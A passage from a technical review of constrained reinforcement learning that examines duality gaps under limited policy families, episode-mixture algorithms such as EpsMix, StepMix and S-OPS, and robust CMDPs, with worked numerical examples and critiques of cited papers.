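If ε really is very small, we can supply the missing comparison. Let ξ = B_c ε/(1 − γ)², and take the best unrestricted policy for a budget of b − ξ. Some parameterized policy imitates it to within ε. That policy costs at most b and loses at most B_r ε/(1 − γ)² in reward. Since F is concave, tightening the budget by ξ loses at most ξ times the multiplier at the tighter budget, λ_ξ. Hence

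F_θ(b) ≥ F(b) − (B_r + λ_ξ B_c) ε/(1 − γ)².

So a family that nearly satisfies the condition has almost no gap. The forgetful robot is far from satisfying it. Its closest approximation to "risky first, safe second" is x = 0.5, which differs from the target by 1 in each state.

### When common networks meet the condition

A network that chooses among a few discrete actions and sees the full state can, in principle, meet the condition if it has enough units. The condition is harder to meet with continuous actions. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that commonly used policies are not necessarily universal, because the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

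Suppose an agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, with cost a and reward 10a². With a budget of 0.5, the best policy picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns 5. A bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 meets the same budget but earns only 10 × (0.25 + 0.01) = 2.6. A larger network would compute the mean more accurately, but the curve would still have one peak. Universal approximation theorems for neural networks don't guarantee the condition in Theorem 2, because they concern functions, such as the one from states to means, and the condition concerns whole distributions over actions.

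### The two-bridge grid with coarser maps

The two-bridge grid experiment described earlier also tested the effect of a limited policy. The basic policy is a table with an entry for each of the four moves in every cell, and a softmax function turns these entries into probabilities. This table can approximate any stationary policy arbitrarily closely, so it meets the ε-universal condition. This is consistent with the gap vanishing under the exact shortest-path solver.

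Paternain and colleagues then grouped neighbouring cells so that all cells in a group shared one set of action probabilities. The agent could not tell the cells of a group apart, which is the forgetful robot's limitation on a larger scale. The measured gap grew as the groups became coarser. With very coarse groups, the agent could not learn a successful route.

The trend agrees with Theorem 2, but it does not isolate the duality gap. A shortest path may need different moves in two cells of the same group, so the exact solver from the basic experiment does not directly apply to grouped cells. The coarse results therefore probably reflect both the grouping and imperfect learning. They also come from a single small grid, where the coarsest groups prevent the agent from steering towards either bridge.

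### Limited form, imperfect training and a true gap

Suppose training ends with a policy that meets the budget and earns R. Its shortfall from the unrestricted optimum is the sum of three parts:

F − R = (F − D_θ) + (D_θ − F_θ) + (F_θ − R).

The difference F − D_θ is the shortfall that the limited form causes even in the dual problem, and Theorem 2 bounds only this part. The second part, D_θ − F_θ, is the duality gap of the family. The last part, F_θ − R, is due to imperfect training.

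| Example with a budget of 0.5 | F | D_θ | F_θ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful robot, trained to x = 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Random choice of route A or C, with C at most 30% of the time, trained to 20% | 7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The delivery robot in the second row loses 1.2 because its controller cannot choose route C often enough, and 0.6 because training stopped early. Its policy family has no gap, since every mixture of two permitted probabilities is also permitted. The forgetful robot loses 2.5 to the gap and 0.9 to training. A more flexible controller would help both robots, and further training could recover the training losses. A better multiplier would not reduce the forgetful robot's gap.

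Training can be imperfect for several reasons. Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm comes within some δ of the best Lagrangian at every multiplier. With λ = 5, a forgetful robot that starts with x below 0.25 and follows the gradient ends at x = 0, where the Lagrangian is 2.5. At x = 1 it is 7.5, so δ is at least 5 for that starting point. The error in their convergence theorem (Theorem 3) includes δ and a term for the step size of the multiplier updates. The theorem bounds the dual value the algorithm reaches, but not the reward or cost of the policy in use at that moment.

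An engineer usually sees only the trained policy's results and an estimate of the dual value, so a gap can look like bad training. A sudden jump in cost as λ crosses some value doesn't distinguish the two, because the cost also jumps for a robot with a straight frontier and no gap. Enforcing the budget directly is more informative. For the forgetful robot, a search over x within the budget finds 2.5 immediately, and restarting it from other points would never find more.

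### Agents that act independently

Policies under which several agents choose their actions independently also form a limited family. For example, two robots could replace the forgetful robot and act at the same moment without seeing each other's choices. If they take the risky action with probabilities p and q, the reward is 10pq and the cost is (p + q)/2, as for the robot with only a clock. A central controller could make both robots act safely half of the time and both take the risk the other half, for a reward of 5. Both robots then take the risk with probability 0.5, whereas robots that each took it independently half of the time would both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

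Chen, Huang and Zhou show that this independence adds quadratic equations to the linear program for occupancy measures, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems in general. They construct an example with a duality gap of 3/4. Their proof uses the earlier argument about deterministic policies. A deterministic joint policy has no random choices to coordinate, so independent agents can carry it out, and their dual value equals a central controller's optimum. A gap therefore exists exactly when every optimal policy for the central controller requires the agents to coordinate their random choices.

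The gap has practical consequences for safety. In the same example, a primal-dual method that solved each step exactly still violated the constraints at every iteration. An alternative method reduces whichever constraint violation the agents currently have, and improves the reward when they have none. From suitable starting points, it settled close to the best permitted policy. In another example from Chen, Huang and Zhou, however, the primal-dual method finds the optimum in one iteration, while the alternative never satisfies the constraint from certain starting points.

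When each agent also has its own neural network, the errors accumulate. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) proves that if each agent's network can approximate its policies to within εₙ, the error of the joint policy is at most the sum of the εₙ. Twenty agents with an error of 0.01 each could have a joint error of up to 0.2. The paper also notes that the positive gap of the multi-agent problem persists after parameterization. No network can remove this gap while the agents act independently.

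### How applied papers use the theorem

Engineers often cite the zero-gap result to justify training a network with a multiplier. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies how to charge a fleet of buses cheaply without letting their batteries run too low. A central policy assigns the chargers, and a separate agent for each bus sets the charging power. The paper restates Theorem 2 and asserts that deep networks can model any policy to within a stated accuracy, but it does not measure ε.

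The assertion is plausible for the central policy if the network is large enough. Qi and colleagues state that analogous results hold for the individual buses, but each bus's agent sees only its own state and the charger assignment, and chooses its power independently of the others. A duality gap can occur under these conditions, although nobody has shown that one does in this task.

Their bound also contains a discount factor, but their rewards and costs are undiscounted sums over one day. Without discounting, the same argument over T steps gives a bound in which ε is multiplied by T(T + 1)/2. A day of ten-minute steps has T = 144, so the multiplier is about 10,400. With ε = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the bound allows the total reward, which is at most 144, to change by about 104, before adding the term for the constraint.

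Deterministic policy networks raise a different problem. In *A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications*, Aygün, Vitale and colleagues (2026) route data packets through a network at the lowest cost while delivering a required share of them on time. They cite an earlier proof that the duality gap is zero, then introduce a parameterized policy without stating what it must be able to represent. They train it with a multi-agent form of deterministic policy gradient, which learns deterministic policies. The exception for atomless problems does not apply directly, because the state consists of whole numbers of packets.

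In the simulations, the trained agents met delivery targets that existing methods missed, at lower cost than other methods designed to maximize timely delivery. These results don't depend on the theorem, since anyone can measure the share of packets that arrive on time. The further claim that the method finds the optimal policy would need the theorem.

In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) first train policies for several fixed weightings of the objectives, then fill the spaces between them by improving one objective while keeping the others above set levels. They state that strong duality, or a zero duality gap, holds under Slater's condition, and then search over parameterized policies. This claim is hard to reconcile with using constraints to find policies that weights miss, because if the frontier of the parameterized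 policies were concave, weights would already reach every best trade-off in value, apart from ties. The second stage is most useful when the frontier is not concave or the first stage has tried too few weights.

Liu and colleagues enforce their constraints with a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls steeply as the policy approaches a limit. For one constraint, they bound the resulting loss by 1/t, where a larger t makes the barrier weaker away from the limit. On the forgetful robot, the method maximizes 10x² + log(0.5 − x)/t. With t = 1 the loss is about 1.19, which exceeds the bound of 1. The bound can fail here because its standard proof requires a concave problem, and this one is not concave. With t = 100, the method still finds the policy that no multiplier selects, choosing x ≈ 0.499 and losing only about 0.01.

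*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) is more explicit about its assumptions. It replaces plain averages with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, and its proof assumes an ε-universal parameterization and a feasible parameterized problem before applying Theorem 2. However, it uses the same printed factor of ε/(1 − γ), so its error bound needs the same correction.

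### Language models and the size of the approximation error

Constrained training of language models typically maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping a measure of harm within a limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves its guarantees for policies of unrestricted form. It leaves parameterized policies to future work because they can make the problem non-convex.

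*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead derives strong duality from Slater's condition within the parameterized family. That condition alone cannot be sufficient, because the forgetful robot satisfies it (x = 0 leaves the whole budget unused) and still has a gap of 2.5. The paper also requires every response to have at least some minimum probability, but the robot's gap is still about 2.4 if x must lie between 0.01 and 0.99.

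The objective in that paper also subtracts a penalty that could close the gap. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Suppose the forgetful robot's reference policy takes each action half of the time. If β is at least 2.5, subtracting the penalty adds enough downward curvature to offset the upward curvature of 10x², so the objective becomes concave in x and the gap disappears.

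The robot does not benefit from this, because the gap closes through the dual value falling to 2.5 while the best permitted policy stays at x = 0.5. A robot with memory would score about 3.6 under the same penalty at β = 2.5. The remaining shortfall of 1.1 comes entirely from the limited form of the policy, so a zero gap within a family of policies does not show that the family is good enough.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, include the approximation error in their result. Their method alternates between maximizing the Lagrangian over the language model's parameters and updating the multipliers. They bound the difference between the best value over all distributions of responses and the dual value over the model's parameters, which is the comparison made in Theorem 2. They also bound how far the trained model's reward and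 constraint values are from the optimum when the multipliers are nearly right. They conclude that the method finds an optimal constrained model "up to an LLM parametrization gap". They tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be helpful and safe.

The gap may be small for language models, because each word they generate can depend on all the previous ones. This gives them the memory that the forgetful robot lacks. If half of a model's answers should be cautious and half detailed, the opening words can determine which kind the current answer will be, and the rest can stay consistent with them. How closely a given model can do this in practice has to be tested.

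A designer can test part of it directly by taking two trained policies, one below the budget and one above, and pooling their behaviour in equal parts. The designer then trains a single network to imitate the pool and compares its average reward and cost with the pool's. The forgetful robot would fail this test, because its imitation earns 2.5 and the pool earns 5. Passing shows only that the network can represent this one mixture, but it is the mixture the zero-gap proof would need between those two policies.

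## Algorithms that mix policies across episodes

A designer who has one policy below the budget and another above it can deploy both as an episode mixture. The mixture doesn't change either policy, so it works even when each must be deterministic or restricted to a limited form.

If the delivery robot chooses between routes A and C with equal probability, its expected reward is 7 and its expected cost is 0.5, which closes the duality gap of 1.

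### The weight and the number of policies

Let π₁ cost less than the budget b and π₂ cost more, and let w be the probability of drawing π₂. The mixture's expected cost equals b when

w = (b − C(π₁)) / (C(π₂) − C(π₁)).

The numerator is the amount by which π₁'s cost falls below the budget, and the denominator is that amount plus the amount by which π₂'s cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.3, the robot should take route C on 30% of deliveries, for an expected reward of 5.8. With a budget of 0.5, the forgetful robot doubles its reward to 5 by drawing x = 0 or x = 1 with equal probability.

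The policies to mix are those that maximize the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ*. If the duality gap is positive, they include some under the budget and some over it, such as routes A and C at λ = 6. A mixture of them that uses exactly the budget on average earns D(b).

With one budget, a third policy never helps. If a mixture gives positive weight to three policies, the designer can shift weight among them while keeping the total weight and expected cost fixed. Expected reward changes linearly along such a shift, so the designer can choose a direction that does not lower it and keep shifting until one weight reaches zero. For example, drawing A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 6.5. Moving B's weight equally to A and C keeps the expected cost the same and raises the expected reward to 7.

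By the same argument, K budgets require at most K + 1 policies. The mixture described for the monitoring task used four policies for two requirements, but an agent can get the same averages by alternating between R0 and R2 with probability 2/3 and staying in R1 with probability 1/3.

In 2009, Vamplew and colleagues proposed this kind of construction for multi-objective learning, which they called stochastic mixture policies. They built the mixtures from deterministic policies found by maximizing weighted sums of the objectives.

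The formula for w assumes that the designer knows both costs. If route C really costs 1.4, a fair draw costs 0.7 instead of 0.5. An agent that is still learning can only estimate the costs, so the algorithms below use pessimistic estimates. They mix a promising new policy with a safe one so that the agent can try the new policy before it has enough data to be confident that the policy stays within the limit. There is no duality gap to close, because these algorithms allow all randomized policies.

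### StepMix and EpsMix

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that starts with a reliable baseline policy and tries to improve on it while keeping expected total reward at or above a floor f in every episode. This is a CMDP in which the cost is lost reward. Earlier methods applied the floor to cumulative reward, so the agent could run the baseline for a while and use the surplus to offset later exploration, which an episode-wise floor prevents.

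In each episode, both of the paper's algorithms estimate the transition probabilities from past data. They then compute an optimistic policy, which would be best if the uncertain values were as favourable as the data allow. They also compute lower confidence bounds, which the true expected rewards exceed with high probability.

EpsMix compares the lower bounds of the optimistic policy and the baseline with the floor f. If the optimistic policy's bound is at least f, the agent runs that policy. If both bounds are below f, it runs the baseline, which the designer already knows to be safe. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random for the whole episode, with probabilities that make the expected bound equal f. For example, if the floor is 2.2, the baseline's bound is 2.4 and the optimistic policy's bound is 1.4, the agent picks the optimistic policy with probability (2.4 − 2.2)/(2.4 − 1.4)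 = 20%.

StepMix builds a series of candidate policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that. It finds the smallest h for which the candidate's lower bound reaches the floor. Unless h is 0, it mixes this candidate with the one that switches a step earlier, whose bound is below the floor. It mixes them within the episode by averaging their action probabilities.

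Averaging action probabilities failed in the market example because the bold and cautious policies differed at both junctions. StepMix's two candidate policies differ at only one step, so they reach that step with the same state frequencies and behave identically afterwards. Averaging their action probabilities therefore also averages their occupancy measures.

Li and colleagues prove the same two guarantees for both algorithms. With high probability, the floor holds in every episode. The total regret, the accumulated shortfall from the best policy's expected reward, grows over K episodes as √(H³SAK), up to logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This matches the best possible rate without a floor. The floor adds a term that grows as Δ/κ² when κ is small, where Δ is the baseline's shortfall from the best policy and κ is its margin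 above the floor. This term is at least 1 + Δ/κ times a known lower bound, a large factor if the baseline barely clears the floor, although Li and colleagues describe the two as matching up to a constant.

The first guarantee means something different for each algorithm. StepMix runs a single policy whose expected reward is at least f. For EpsMix, the expectation also averages over the random choice of policy, so the policy it runs in a given episode can fall below f. In the numerical example, EpsMix spends one episode in five on a policy that may have an expected reward of only 1.4. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call EpsMix less conservative for that reason. They motivate the episode-wise floor with a robot that should suffer no damage while learning to walk, but neither algorithm guarantees that the robot avoids damage, because even StepMix's floor applies to an average over possible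 outcomes.

The main experiment used an environment with five states, five actions and three steps, with random rewards and transitions. Over ten trials at each setting, StepMix and EpsMix ran the baseline at first, then converged to the optimal policy without violating the floor. EpsMix converged slightly faster. An algorithm with no floor also converged, but it violated the floor in early episodes. A higher floor delayed both StepMix and EpsMix, and a better baseline improved their performance throughout. The absence of violations is weaker evidence for EpsMix, because a mixture can stay above the floor on average while some of the policies drawn from it fall below.

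A second experiment compared StepMix and EpsMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP, earlier algorithms for general cost limits. None of the four violated the limit. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline but accumulated much more regret than either StepMix or EpsMix, and OptPess-LP never left it.

Mixing is temporary in both algorithms. The proof shows that the number of episodes in which StepMix runs anything other than the optimistic policy grows at most as the squared logarithm of K. However, this bound includes a constant of about 10¹⁵, so it gives no useful estimate of how long mixing will last.

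### S-OPS

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, apply the draw to cost limits. In their setting, rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, while costs vary at random around fixed but unknown averages. The agent knows one policy that stays strictly within every budget, and it knows that policy's expected costs. Their example is a "do-nothing" policy.

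Before each episode, their algorithm S-OPS chooses an optimistic policy from those that might satisfy the budgets if the true costs were at the low end of their estimated ranges. It then evaluates that policy pessimistically, using the high end of each range and the least favourable transition probabilities. Let c̄ be the resulting upper estimate of expected cost, and let β be the known cost of the safe policy. If c̄ is within the budget b, the agent runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise, it runs the safe policy for the whole episode with probability

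(c̄ − b) / (c̄ − β),

which makes the average of c̄ and β equal to b. With several budgets, it uses the highest of these probabilities. The table gives an example with ten steps that cost at most 1 each, a budget of 2 and a safe policy that costs 1.

| Upper estimate of the optimistic policy's cost | Probability of the safe policy | Probability of the optimistic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (nothing known) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
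| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 or less | 0 | 1 |

The upper estimate can never exceed the maximum possible cost, so the probability of exploring never falls below its value in the first row. The regret proof relies on this minimum, which is higher when the safe policy has more slack. When the slack is small, halving it multiplies the regret bound by 4. Stradi and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the slack is unavoidable. Any algorithm whose total violation over T episodes grows more slowly than √T must, in some problems, have regret at least on the order of √T divided by the slack.

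Stradi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, S-OPS keeps expected cost within budget in every episode. As with EpsMix, this expectation includes the random draw of which policy to run. Suppose the budget is 2, the safe policy costs 1, and the optimistic policy has an upper cost estimate of 5 but a true expected cost of 4. The mixture then has an expected cost of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75, which is within budget, but one episode in four runs a policy that costs twice the budget on average. They criticize weaker constraints for letting low costs in some episodes cancel high costs in others, since avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. S-OPS prevents this cancellation between episodes but allows it between the two possible results of a single draw.

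Another of their algorithms, CV-OPS, does not need to know a safe policy in advance. It first uses a limited number of episodes to learn one, during which it may exceed the budgets, and then runs S-OPS. The "safe policy" it passes to S-OPS is an episode mixture that draws with equal probability from all the policies tried in the learning phase. This mixture has slack on average, but some of its policies may exceed the budget, so an agent that draws the safe option can still run an unsafe policy.

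### Moving weight from a safe policy to a candidate

In constrained meta-learning, an agent trains on many simulated versions of a task and then adapts to an unseen real version. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, require the limit to hold throughout this adaptation. Their training phase produces a near-optimal policy for each of a representative set of simulated tasks, and one policy that is safe on all of those tasks.

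During testing, the algorithm selects the policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate. It deploys a mixture that draws the candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise, starting with α = 0. After each episode, it compares the average observed reward and cost with the mixture's predicted values from training. If the differences are larger than sampling and training errors can explain, it discards the candidate and starts again at α = 0 with the next one. If the differences stay within that margin over enough episodes, it raises α.

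The paper states its limit as a minimum of zero on a discounted total whose steps each lie between −1 and 1. If the safe policy has a total of v, and the training errors are small enough to ignore, the first positive weight is

α = v / (v + 2/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and v = 1, this is 1/21, or about 5%. Even if the candidate had the worst possible total, −10, the mixture's expected total would be about 0.48. Each later update multiplies the odds of drawing the candidate, α/(1 − α), by 1.5. In this example, the probability of drawing it passes one half after eight more updates and 99% after nineteen. It stops just short of 1 because the training errors are not exactly zero.

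Ni and Kamgarpour define a mixture as drawing a policy once at the beginning and following it for all time steps, so the draw is per episode. They also call the mixture Markovian, meaning that its actions depend only on the current state. Each policy in the mixture is Markovian, but the mixture is not, because its actions also depend on the initial draw. Stradi and colleagues call the same construction non-Markovian. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm is consistent with a draw per episode, because it predicts the mixture's reward and cost by averaging those of the two policies. This is exact for an episode mixture but generally wrong when the agent averages action probabilities at each step.

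The experiment used a 7 by 7 grid in which the agent's moves sometimes went in a random direction. The best route was a shortcut between two unsafe areas when this noise was low, and a path along the edge of the grid when it was high. On ten test tasks with different noise levels, the algorithm had about half the regret of the best of three alternatives. All four methods started from the same safe policy and satisfied the limit during testing.

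The limit in this experiment was a discounted cost of 1.5, and each entry into an unsafe area added a cost of 10 before discounting. A single entry in the first 18 steps therefore exceeds the limit. The results show that the agent entered these areas rarely enough to meet the limit on average, but they don't show that it always avoided them.

### Mixing in the proof but not in deployment

A proof that an algorithm works can use a mixture of policies even if the algorithm never deploys one. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also assumes a known safe policy, but its algorithm runs that policy only while the agent has too little data about it to confirm its safety margin. In the paper's simplest setting, where each episode has a single step, the number of such episodes grows logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

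In all other episodes, the agent looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that meet the limit even under pessimistic estimates. The proof shows that such a policy exists by mixing the safe policy with the optimal one, giving the optimal policy a weight of m/(m + u). Here, m is the safe policy's margin after subtracting the uncertainty about it, and u is the uncertainty about the optimal policy. Kitamura and colleagues point out that the agent never has to compute this mixture. As with StepMix, the single policy it runs in each episode meets the limit in expectation, without averaging over a choice of policies.

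### Equal averages with unequal spread

An episode mixture has the same expected cost as a suitable stationary randomized policy, but its cost can vary much more between episodes. Suppose a trip has ten steps, and at each step the robot takes either a safe street or a risky one that adds 0.1 to the cost. The table compares three ways of taking the risky street at half of the steps on average.

| Procedure | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Episodes that cost 0.9 or more |
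|---|---|---|---|
| Draw "all safe" or "all risky" once per episode | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Draw safe or risky at each step | 0.5 | 0.16 | About 1% |
| Take five safe streets, then five risky ones | 0.5 | 0 | None |

The cost of a draw between policies with fixed costs C₁ and C₂ has a standard deviation of √(w(1 − w)) |C₁ − C₂|, so mixing policies with similar costs produces little spread. StepMix builds policies like the one in the last row of the table. With a budget of 0.45, StepMix's approach would mix "six safe, then four risky" with "five safe, then five risky", and each episode would cost 0.4 or 0.5. EpsMix's approach would draw "all risky" 45% of the time, and each episode would cost 0 or 1.

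The comparison changes somewhat when risky streets cause harm only some of the time. Suppose each risky street instead has a 10% chance of causing an accident, independently of the others. Both random procedures then cause 0.5 accidents per episode on average, but drawing once per episode concentrates the accidents in fewer episodes. With one draw per episode, about 33% of episodes have at least one accident and about 3.5% have three or more. When the robot draws at each step, the figures are 40% and 1.2%.

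In the three-route example, each delivery involves only one choice, so drawing a policy at each step is the same as drawing one per episode. For the forgetful robot, drawing at each step would halve the reward.

### A limited number of episodes

An expected cost is an average over possible draws, but an operator sees only some of them. If the delivery robot makes 20 deliveries and draws route A or C with equal probability each time, it takes route C ten times on average. There is about a 13% chance that it takes route C at least 13 times, which makes its average cost at least 0.65 against a budget of 0.5. The chance that it exceeds the budget by any amount is about 41%.

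More deliveries bring the average closer to the budget, but the total tends to move further from it.

| Deliveries | Standard deviation of the average cost | Standard deviation of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 |

Whether this matters depends on the scale of the system. If a service randomly assigns each of 10,000 users one of two equally likely policies, the share who get each policy will be within one percentage point of 50% about 95% of the time. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare a mixture of deterministic policies to a randomized experiment on a population of users. They use mixtures to explore while changing the deployed policy as few times as possible. For a family of problems with d features and H steps, any algorithm that deploys one deterministic policy at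 a time needs on the order of dH deployments in the worst case. With mixtures, their algorithm needs only about H, because different users test different policies at the same time.

A fixed schedule removes the variation that comes from the random draw. If the robot alternates between routes A and C, starting with A, it takes route C exactly ten times in 20 deliveries. The average cost so far never exceeds 0.5 per delivery, because each delivery by route C follows one by route A. Fixed schedules work for other weights too. With a budget of 0.3 per delivery, the robot can take route C whenever the unused budget has reached 1, which happens on deliveries 4, 7 and 10, and then repeat the pattern. The robot therefore has to divide its deliveries between the two routes to close the gap, but it doesn't have to choose at random. An operator who cannot allow random choices can still earn an average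 of 7 this way if the budget applies to the average over many deliveries.

A fixed schedule cannot replace the random draw in EpsMix or S-OPS without weakening their guarantees. Suppose EpsMix ran the optimistic policy in every fifth episode instead of with probability 20%. In the long run, each policy would run as often as it does under the draw, but the expected reward in every fifth episode could be as low as 1.4, below the floor of 2.2. Only the average over many episodes would be sure to stay above the floor, which is the cumulative limit that Li and colleagues set out to improve on. EpsMix meets its floor in each episode only because nobody knows which policy will run until the draw.

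## Safety limits on worst cases, peaks and tails

The earlier results assume that the budget limits average cost and that the designer knows the transition probabilities. Safety requirements are often different. A designer may want a limit to hold even if the model of the task is somewhat wrong, or may need to limit the cost at the worst moment of an episode, the chance of any failure, or the average cost over the worst outcomes. When an agent picks one of two policies at random, its expected cost is the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs, which is why mixing makes the frontier concave. Other measures of harm do not always average this way.

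### A task with uncertain transition probabilities

In a robust CMDP, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some range. A policy's reward is its expected total under the probabilities in that range that are worst for reward, and each constraint must hold under the probabilities that are worst for that constraint. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a problem can have a duality gap even when every stationary randomized policy is allowed.

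The example has two states, called the base and the outpost here. At the base, the agent either stays or sets out. If it sets out, it reaches the outpost with probability m and otherwise remains at the base. From the outpost, it always returns at the next step. The designer knows only that m is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each step at the base earns a reward of 1, and each step at the outpost adds 1 to a second total, which must reach a minimum. The discount factor is 0.5.

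Let x be the probability that the agent sets out when it is at the base, and let V be its expected discounted reward from there. It earns 1 now. With probability xm it then spends a step at the outpost before it is back at the base, and otherwise it is at the base again straight away. Hence

V = 1 + γ(1 − xm)V + γ²xmV,  so  V = 2 / (1 + 0.5xm) when γ = 0.5.

The discounted weights of all steps add up to 2, so the outpost's total is 2 − V = xm / (1 + 0.5xm).

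The worst case for reward is m = 0.75, because the agent then leaves the base most often. The worst case for the outpost is m = 0.25. The guaranteed totals are therefore

reward: 16 / (8 + 3x)  and  outpost: 2x / (8 + x).

Suppose the outpost's total must be at least 0.1. Solving 2x / (8 + x) = 0.1 gives x = 8/19, or about 0.42. A higher x lowers the reward, so the best guaranteed reward is 16 / (8 + 24/19) = 19/11 ≈ 1.727.

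The Lagrangian adds λ times the amount by which the outpost's total exceeds 0.1. As x goes from 0 to 1, the Lagrangian never rises and then falls, so its maximum is at one of the two ends. It equals 2 − 0.1λ at x = 0 and 16/11 + λ(2/9 − 1/10) at x = 1. These are equal at λ = 27/11, which gives a dual value of 193/110 ≈ 1.755. The duality gap is 193/110 − 190/110 = 3/110, or about 0.027.

| Policy | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed outpost total | Lagrangian at λ = 27/11 |
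|---|---|---|---|
| Never set out (x = 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Set out with probability 8/19 | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always set out (x = 1) | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

Eliminating x from the two formulas gives the whole frontier. If the required total is u, the best guaranteed reward is (2 − u) / (1 + u), which is convex in u. The first small amount of guaranteed time at the outpost lowers this reward at a rate of 3 per unit of time, and the last at a rate of only about 2. Every policy with x strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore an unsupported point.

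The bend comes from evaluating the two totals under different values of m. Under any single value, they add up to 2, so the frontier is a straight line and the gap is zero. The agent cannot set out again while it is at the outpost, so raising x has diminishing effects on both totals. These effects diminish faster when m is high, which is the case that determines guaranteed reward. The two worst cases cannot occur together. For example, at x = 8/19, if m is 0.75, the reward is 1.727 but the outpost's total is 0.273, well above the requirement.

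With these parameters, no choice of u gives a gap much above 0.027. Wider uncertainty and a longer horizon increase the gap. For example, if γ is 0.99 and m can range from 0.01 to 1, a required total of 0.49 gives a gap of about 8, where the highest possible reward is 100.

Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22 for the original parameters at a required total of 1, but no stationary policy can meet this requirement, because the highest total any can guarantee is 2/9. Their formula for the best policy gives x = 8, which is not a probability. Substituting it yields a reward of 1/2 and a dual value of −5/11, which differ by 21/22. These values are also in the wrong order, because a dual value can never be below the best attainable reward. The paper defines the gap as the best reward minus the dual value, so it cannot be positive when some policy meets the constraint. This example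 does not demonstrate a gap, but the theorem is still correct, because a required total of 0.1 gives a true gap of 3/110.

### Mixing policies in the robust problem

Suppose that the agent tosses a biased coin at the start of each episode. With probability 0.45 it sets out at every opportunity, and otherwise it never leaves the base. The guaranteed total at the outpost is 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, and the guaranteed reward is

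0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 16/11 = 193/110.

The mixture therefore attains the dual value and closes the gap.

Under any one set of transition probabilities, a mixture's expected cost is the weighted average of its policies' expected costs. No single set can raise that average above what it would be if each policy faced its own worst set, so the mixture's worst-case cost is at most the weighted average of the policies' separate worst-case costs. Similarly, its worst-case reward is at least the weighted average of their worst-case rewards. Allowing episode mixtures therefore makes the frontier concave again.

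A mixture's worst-case expected harm can even be lower than the average of its policies' worst-case harms. Suppose one of two bridges is icy, but nobody knows which, and crossing the icy one causes 1 unit of harm. Always crossing the same bridge has a worst-case harm of 1. Choosing by a fair coin toss has a worst-case expected harm of 0.5, because it leads to the safe bridge half the time, whichever one is icy. This benefit disappears if the ice can depend on the result of the toss, for instance if an adversary sees the result before deciding which bridge to ice.

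In an ordinary CMDP, a stationary randomized policy could replace the coin toss. Here no stationary policy matches the mixture for both values of m, because the conversion formula gives a different answer for each. At m = 0.25, the replacement sets out with probability x = 8/19, or 0.421. At m = 0.75, x is 72/193, or 0.373, because an agent that keeps setting out spends less of its time at the base when m is higher. With x = 0.421, the agent meets the requirement, but its guaranteed reward is only 1.727. With x = 0.373, its guaranteed reward is 193/110, or about 1.755, but it guarantees only about 0.089 at the outpost.

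An agent with memory can match the mixture without a separate coin toss. It sets out with probability 0.45 at the first step and then repeats its first choice whenever it is at the base. More generally, an agent that remembers all its past states and actions can reproduce any episode mixture. At each step, it needs the probability that the mixture would have drawn each policy, given its history so far. The transition probabilities cancel out of that calculation, so the agent doesn't need to know them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warns that policies that depend on the whole history may be difficult to store and deploy. In this example, the agent has to remember only its first choice.

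Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) proved strong duality for robust constrained problems in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*. According to Ma and colleagues, the proof covers only agents that pick a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round. They object that this redefines the problem, because the classical formulation allows all randomized policies. The two results are compatible, because the mixture that closes the gap above consists of two deterministic policies and is therefore in the class that Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues use. The counterexample concerns agents that choose afresh at each step without memory. Such agents lose nothing in an ordinary CMDP, but they can lose reward in a robust one.

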